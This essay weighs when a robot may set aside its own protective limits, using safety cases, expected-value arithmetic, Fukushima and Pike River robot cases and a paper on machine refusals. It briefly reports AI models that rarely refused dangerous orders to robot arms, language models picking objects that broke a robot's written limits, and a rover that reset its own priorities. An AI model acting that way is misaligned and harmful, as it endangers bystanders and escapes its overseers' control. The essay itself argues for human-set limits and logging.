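In tests on real robot arms, AI models rarely refused even when the order itself was dangerous. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a benchmark in which three AI models controlled pairs of arms and received five hazardous orders. The models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the trials were evenly divided, that model refused that order every time, and all other combinations of model and order produced two refusals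 in 280 trials. Refusal was therefore an unreliable safeguard in these tests, although the refusal counts don't show whether the arms would have succeeded in hurting anyone.

### Failing the task instead of breaking a rule

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models, published in September 2026, requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The code would govern a robot only through the model that instructs it, so the robot's motor limits and emergency stop would still have to work if the model did not follow the code.

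When AutoRT's robots failed a task, they usually just left a sponge on a counter. A humanoid holding a heavy door open for someone would need an approved way to exit the task, of the kind Gill-Lakhowal proposed, and its developer would have to include it in the written rules.

Such a code would also make self-protection limits strict if the rules included them. A robot with a written lifting limit of 10 kilograms would have to leave a 12-kilogram beam on a trapped person, even if its arm could lift the beam with some damage to its gears. The model could report the conflict and ask for permission, but someone with override authority would have to relax the limit, either at that moment or in advance by writing an emergency exception.

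## Arguments for and against letting a robot set its own protection aside

Before engineers write an emergency exception into a robot's limits, they should be able to show that using it is acceptably safe. They do this with a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a study for NASA, describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim states what the engineers want to establish, evidence supports the claim, and an argument explains why the evidence is enough.

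Alves and colleagues give a small example in which the top claim is that a program is correct. Test results, with a description of what the tests covered, support the subclaim that engineers have tested the program adequately. Version records support the subclaim that the program in service is the one the engineers tested. They want the top claim to follow logically from the subclaims, so that any doubt lies in the evidence, where people can examine it. They also want the argument's writers to keep looking for flaws until they can't imagine any new information that would change their minds.

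Suppose a tracked robot searches collapsed buildings and its motors normally cut out at 80 °C. An override would let them run at up to 110 °C for ten minutes at most. The top claim of the override's safety case would be that using it to reach a casualty, in a building free of explosive gas, exposes nobody to unacceptable danger.

| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A hot motor won't burn anyone or start a fire | Temperatures measured on the casing, gas readings at the site |
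| A motor failure won't send the robot sliding into someone | Tests in which engineers cut a motor on a slope |
| A dead robot won't block the way to the casualty | Width of the route, trials of a tow line |
| The override can't start by accident or run too long | Tests of the authorisation, the timer and a separate cut-off at 110 °C |
| No other serious danger exists | None |

The last row has no evidence because nobody can test for a danger they haven't thought of. Alves and colleagues consider a catch-all row like this acceptable for systems in unpredictable surroundings, since it at least makes the gap visible. Whoever approves the override then knowingly accepts that gap.

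### What a surviving robot is worth

None of the subclaims covers the robot's survival, so its owner has to decide separately whether the attempt is worth the risk to the machine. Autosub3's owner did this by setting a maximum acceptable chance of losing the submarine. A rescue team can do the same or compare the options directly.

Suppose that when the motor reaches its limit, a robot that obeys the limit has a 0.5 chance of reaching the casualty and a 0.02 chance of never coming back. Pressing on raises these chances to 0.8 and 0.20. Let V be the value of reaching the casualty and R the cost of the robot, in the same units. Pressing on pays if

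0.30V > 0.18R, or V > 0.6R

Hardly anyone would value a life at less than 60% of the price of a robot, so this looks like an easy decision. But a robot that survives can help someone else. If it could later save one more person with a probability of 0.8, losing it costs R + 0.8V, and pressing on pays only if

0.30V > 0.18(R + 0.8V), or V > 1.15R

| People the robot could help later | Pressing on pays if |
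|---|---|
| None | V > 0.6R |
| One | V > 1.15R |
| Two | V > 15R |
| Three | Never |

With two later people and a $100,000 robot, V has to exceed $1.5 million. Many rescuers would still press on, but the margin is tiny, because they gain 0.30 rescues now and lose 0.288 later. If the chance of losing the robot were 0.21 instead of 0.20, pressing on would lose more lives than it saved, so no value of V could justify it.

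Much of the value of self-protection therefore comes from the robot's later tasks, and comparatively little from its price. If the truck carried a spare robot that could do those tasks equally well, the threshold would fall back to 0.6R.

### Machines are replaceable, but some chances are not

People who favour letting a robot risk itself often begin with the point that it is only a machine. Greenemeier, reporting for *Scientific American*, calls mine-rescue robots "expendable" if a roof caves in again, though he adds that they have had limited success. In a related argument reported by Carnegie Mellon University, its roboticist Red Whittaker suggested that a robot might have driven quickly to the men trapped in the Sago mine disaster of January 2006. Rescuers there advanced in short stages, stopping each time to set up communications, and took more than a day to reach the miners, only one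 of whom survived.

How much this justifies depends on whether the robot could try again. Suppose the casualty can wait 20 minutes while the motor cools, and that waiting gives a 0.75 chance of a rescue and a 0.05 chance of losing the robot. Pressing on immediately raises the expected benefit by only 0.05V and the expected loss by 0.15R, so it is worthwhile only if V exceeds 3R. If the robot could also help one more person later, pressing on is never the better choice.

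Collecting melted fuel at Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese nuclear plant wrecked after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, is an extreme case of a task that can be retried. ABC News' *A glitch halts again Telesco the robot's attempt to get a sample* reports that the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had to suspend the work twice in less than a month in 2024. TEPCO tried again later. The fuel will stay where it is, so there was little reason to risk the robot. By contrast, critical events in spaceflight often can't be retried, as when a probe misses its engine burn.

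Halting can also do harm directly. A fire pump that stopped to save its motor would let a building burn, so the US electrical code forbids automatic overload protection on these pumps, according to EC&M's *Power to the Pump*. EC&M's *NEC Requirements for Fire Pumps* explains that the pump exists to protect people and property and "can be sacrificed if necessary".

This precedent has limits. The code still allows devices that cut the power to protect the supply wiring from a short circuit, and designers size the circuit to make overloads unlikely. A pump also stays in one place, so its designers know roughly what will happen if it burns out, whereas a rescue robot could fail on a staircase or in the only passage to the casualty.

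### The robots lost at Fukushima

Fukushima is a useful case for judging how much a lost robot matters, because TEPCO has lost several there. The first well-known loss was Quince, a tracked robot that surveyed the damaged reactor buildings. In October 2011 its communications cable snagged, stranding it on the third floor of the unit 2 building, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Radiation was too high for workers to fetch it. Koyanagi, one of its developers, says in *New robots to be sent into nuke plant where first failed* that the team couldn't learn enough about the site. The team equipped two successors with radios, so that if one shut down, the other could approach and restart it.

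Quince was replaceable, but its loss interrupted the surveys. Koyanagi's team responded by making robots easier to rescue, which makes them less likely to be lost when they take risks.

In April 2015 TEPCO sent two shape-changing robots into the sealed containment vessel around Fukushima's unit 1 reactor. The first got stuck after about 10 metres, according to Defense One's *These Robots Are Stranded Inside a Nuclear Disaster* (2015). *'Transformer' robot breakdown leaves TEPCO in the dark at Fukushima nuclear plant* reports that TEPCO abandoned it and postponed the second robot's entry, planned for 13 April. The second robot surveyed the vessel from 15 to 20 April, according to *Survey Device (Shape-changing Robot) Deployed to Inspect Interior of Primary Containment Vessel* (2015) by IRID, the research institute behind the robots. It took a different route and completed its mission, but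 TEPCO then abandoned it too because radiation had damaged its camera.

The first loss delayed the work by only a couple of days, which supports the argument that machines are replaceable. The second loss mattered even less because the robot had already done its job.

Two robots sent into unit 2 in February 2017 are a harder case. One had to wash deposits off a rail for a scorpion-shaped robot to crawl along later. TEPCO (2017) had designed the cleaning robot and its cameras to withstand 100 sieverts an hour for 10 hours, a total of 1,000 sieverts. The robot measured up to 650 sieverts an hour, with a margin of error of 30%, and at that rate it would reach its limit in 1.2 to 2.2 hours. Its camera image darkened after about two hours. The operators pulled it out seven hours early because it might get stranded if the camera failed completely, according to Asahi Shimbun's *Radiation level in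 Fukushima No. 2 reactor measured higher*. It had cleared a fifth of the planned area.

A week later, the scorpion robot stopped about three metres short of its target when one of its crawler belts jammed, according to World Nuclear News' *Robot surveys Fukushima Daiichi containment vessel*. Nuclear Engineering International attributes the jam to debris on the rail, though TEPCO wasn't sure whether radiation had also contributed. Protecting the cleaning robot may therefore have helped cause the scorpion robot's failure.

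Even so, pulling the cleaning robot out was probably right. At its pace, cleaning the rest of the rail would have taken another eight hours, and its camera was already failing. If it had broken down on the rail, it could have blocked the way and stopped the scorpion robot much sooner.

*Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022) warns that robots that break down in high radiation may block the way for later exploration. But TEPCO disconnected the scorpion's cable and left the robot where it would not obstruct later surveys. TEPCO completed another survey of the vessel on schedule in January 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco surveys interior of unit 2 containment vessel* (2018). That survey used a camera on a telescopic pipe, which may fit past a wreck that would stop a crawling robot.

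*Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* also describes navigation software that adds radiation readings to a robot's map as a penalty, so the robot can plan routes that reduce its risk of a breakdown. Such planning can prevent some situations in which someone would have to choose between protecting the robot and completing its task.

None of these robots had a casualty to reach, and people controlled them by cable. Their losses are good evidence of the consequences of losing a robot, but not of whether a robot would judge well for itself.

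### When a motor limit protects people

In a coal mine after an explosion, overheating a robot's motor could kill someone. A methane explosion trapped 29 men in New Zealand's Pike River Mine on 19 November 2010, according to RNZ's *Robots in the Pike River Mine*. Rescuers sent in an army bomb-disposal robot, which short-circuited in the wet about 550 metres inside, according to Price's *Pike search efforts still based on robots*. They restarted it, and it reached about 1,000 metres before its battery ran out.

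Critics objected that the Pike River Mine robots weren't flame-proof. AFP (2010) quotes Sean Dessureault, a mining engineer at the University of Arizona, who warned that a robot's heat, sparks or static electricity could set off another explosion. CRASAR's *Pike River Mine robots fails* (2010), a post by a rescue-robot research centre, emphasised that "a single success could save 29 lives".

Both arguments concern the same 29 people, so the robot's price hardly matters. Sending the robot in helps them only if it is more likely to lead to their rescue than to set off an explosion that kills them. The rescuers had to decide without knowing who was alive, so the fact that all 29 men died doesn't settle whether trying was a mistake.

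Some mine robots have more protection against igniting gas. Trevits, Patts and Luxbacher (2018), in *Robotics Technology in Mine Disaster Reconnaissance, Rescue and Recovery*, describe the Gemini-Scout, whose developers changed its software to power it down in high methane concentrations. Another robot, the V2, has explosion-proof motors and was the only one with US approval for use anywhere in an underground coal mine.

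A robot that switches itself off in methane is mainly protecting people, even though it seems to be abandoning its task to protect itself. The motor-temperature override in the invented safety case should therefore be unavailable wherever the robot detects explosive gas, no matter who requests it. However, rescuers would struggle to drag a shut-down V2 out of a narrow tunnel, because it weighs over 1,200 pounds and is 29 inches wide.

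### Unknown faults and thin evidence

A motor may overheat because the robot has been climbing rubble, because dust has blocked its cooling or because a bearing is seizing. A temperature limit protects the motor in all three cases, even if the designer never thought of dust. If an engineer disables the limit so that the robot can keep climbing, the motor also loses that protection against a seizing bearing.

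The best response is to raise the limit temporarily instead of removing it, and to keep checking for faults. If a motor heats up faster than its current should make it, it probably has a fault, and the override should end. This check won't catch every fault, so there is good reason to keep the separate cut-off at 110 °C.

The more difficult problem is that little is known about how a robot performs beyond its limits. To show with 95% confidence that pressing on loses the robot no more than 20% of the time, a team would need 14 hot runs in a row without a loss. Each run could ruin a motor, and a test course may be easier than real rubble. The decision depends heavily on this estimate. In the example with one later person to help, pressing on would never be worthwhile if the true chance of loss were 0.40 instead of 0.20.

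Alves and colleagues accept that some situations call for acting without such evidence. Their example is Air France flight 447, whose airspeed sensors iced up in 2009. The recommended procedure was to hold pitch and thrust constant. They suggest that an automated pilot could offer to do this, although nobody could certify it as safe. Existing automation disconnects in such conditions and leaves the crew to handle the problem. Alves and colleagues argue that automation must "never give up" when there is only one pilot, who may be busy fighting a cockpit fire.

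That argument is persuasive for an aircraft, which has no safe way to stop in mid-air. A tracked robot in a corridor can usually stop safely, so it needs better evidence before it continues. A legged robot standing over a casualty is more like the aircraft, because cutting its motors would make it fall on them.

### Keeping the exception rare

Once an override exists, people may start using it to save time. In the invented example, pressing on adds 0.18 to the chance of losing the robot. A team that used the override on five routine jobs would have about a 63% chance of losing a robot that it would otherwise have kept.

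Alves and colleagues have two similar worries about a mode in which automation never gives up. Designers might use it to avoid proving that the system can handle difficult but foreseeable situations, and the system might enter it without justification. They suggest that an aircraft in this mode should count as having declared an emergency and try to land as soon as possible instead of continuing its mission. A rescue robot could similarly drop minor jobs, such as mapping side rooms, while the override lasts.

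Helicopters show how to keep an exception rare. If one engine fails, some helicopters let the pilot run the remaining engine at a special emergency power level for 30 seconds, or at a slightly lower one for two minutes, to land or climb away. FAA guidance limits these power levels to three uses in one flight and requires inspection and maintenance afterwards. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the helicopter must alert the pilot when the period begins and when it expires. It must also record every use automatically, and only ground maintenance staff may reset the record.

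A helicopter pilot can use the engine's emergency power as soon as an emergency requires it, but a pilot who uses it for convenience faces an inspection and has to justify the decision. The same arrangement would suit a robot's motor limit. But it wouldn't solve the problem of limited evidence, because the regulator also approves the helicopter's emergency ratings.

### Whose machine is it to damage?

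In the cases so far, the robot asks for more freedom to act. A robot may also refuse an order because it would damage the robot. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) considers when a user should be able to overrule such a refusal. It is a position paper, so it offers a proposal and no experiments. The right-hand column below uses examples from the paper.

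| Reason for refusing | May the user override it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No | The robot's battery is empty |
| Danger to the user | Yes | A surgeon wants a risky approach |
| Danger to the environment | No | Workers are near an industrial robot |
| Damage to the machine | "Upon emergency" | A passenger tells a robot taxi to drive off-road |
| The order is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | A passenger needs an illegal U-turn to get to hospital |
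| Inefficiency | "Upon emergency" | Another robot is due to clean the floor later |

Slavkovik and colleagues use "danger to the environment" chiefly to mean danger to other people, who haven't agreed to the risk. The table has no separate row for damage to someone else's property, so it is unclear whether a user could order a robot to break down a neighbour's door.

The paper is also inconsistent about danger to the user. The table allows an override, but the text rules one out for a robot guide dog whose blind owner says "go" as a car runs a red light. The user's knowledge could explain the difference, since the surgeon understands and accepts the risk, while the guide dog's owner doesn't know about the car.

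Slavkovik and colleagues hold that a machine must accept damage to prevent harm to people. They also note that a damaged machine may no longer be able to protect anyone, and that an industrial robot running beyond its specifications may endanger workers. They don't define an emergency or settle who may declare one, so the designer has to decide, for example, whether a passenger who is late for a flight can declare one.

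They then ask, "whose machine is this to damage?" The taxi's passenger doesn't own it and wouldn't normally pay to repair it. They propose two channels. In the first, the robot gives its reasons for refusing, supported by a safety analysis. In the second, the user then supplies proof of authority and agrees to accept liability for the result.

This would discourage frivolous overrides, but it could work badly in a real emergency. An injured passenger can't properly consider a liability agreement, and a rescuer who might have to pay for a $100,000 robot could leave a casualty behind to save it. It would be better for the owner to accept the cost of emergency damage in advance and hold the user responsible only for misuse. Ownership doesn't fully answer the question either, because someone the robot could save tomorrow also has a stake in keeping it intact, and compensation won't replace it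 in time.

### Designer, operator or robot

The designer could decide in advance when to relax a self-protection limit, an operator could decide at the time, or the robot could decide for itself. Each arrangement would need different records and limits.

| Who decides | What to log | Time limit | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer, in advance | The permitted conditions, the tests and the reasons for them | The approval lapses when the motor or software changes | Whether the conditions and the higher limit were sound |
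| Operator, at the time | Name, reason, readings on the display, start and end | One use of a few minutes, then a fresh decision | Whether the emergency was real and the use stayed within the conditions |
| Robot | Sensor readings, estimated risks and the options it rejected | The shortest period, ending early if an operator orders a stop | Nothing, so its manufacturer and owner must answer for it |

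A fire pump's designer decides in advance whether the pump should protect itself. This works well when the right choice is nearly always the same, and it means nobody has to find a switch during a fire. But a rescue robot's designer can't know whether the casualty is still alive or how many others are waiting. Those facts can change whether the robot should risk itself, so a fixed rule would often be wrong.

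The operators of the cleaning robot at Fukushima could respond to what was happening, and they chose to protect the machine. A rescue operator would be under much more pressure to keep going, especially if they could hear the casualty on the radio. The operator may also know less than the designer about what the motor can take. So the operator should decide whether to use the override but shouldn't be able to raise the override's limit.

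A robot can react faster than either and still works when the radio link fails. But it would have to estimate its own chance of failure in the conditions where there is least evidence. Results so far are not encouraging. A simulated delivery rover that changed its own priorities to escape a drone did worse than one that kept to its task, and language models often chose objects that broke a robot's written limits. Someone must also be accountable for any damage, and a robot can't pay compensation or lose a licence.

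The designer should set the highest temperature, the longest duration and the places where the override is unavailable, and the operator should decide whether to use it within those limits. Alves and colleagues suggest that a pilot who overrides an automated system should also be able to record their disagreement, so that engineers can study the case later. A rescue operator should have the same option, including when the robot allows the override and the operator thinks it shouldn't.

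The robot may lose contact with its operator just as the motor reaches its limit. An operator who expects this can grant the override before the robot goes out of range, limited to one casualty and a set number of minutes. If the link then drops, the robot can use the remaining time but can't grant itself more.
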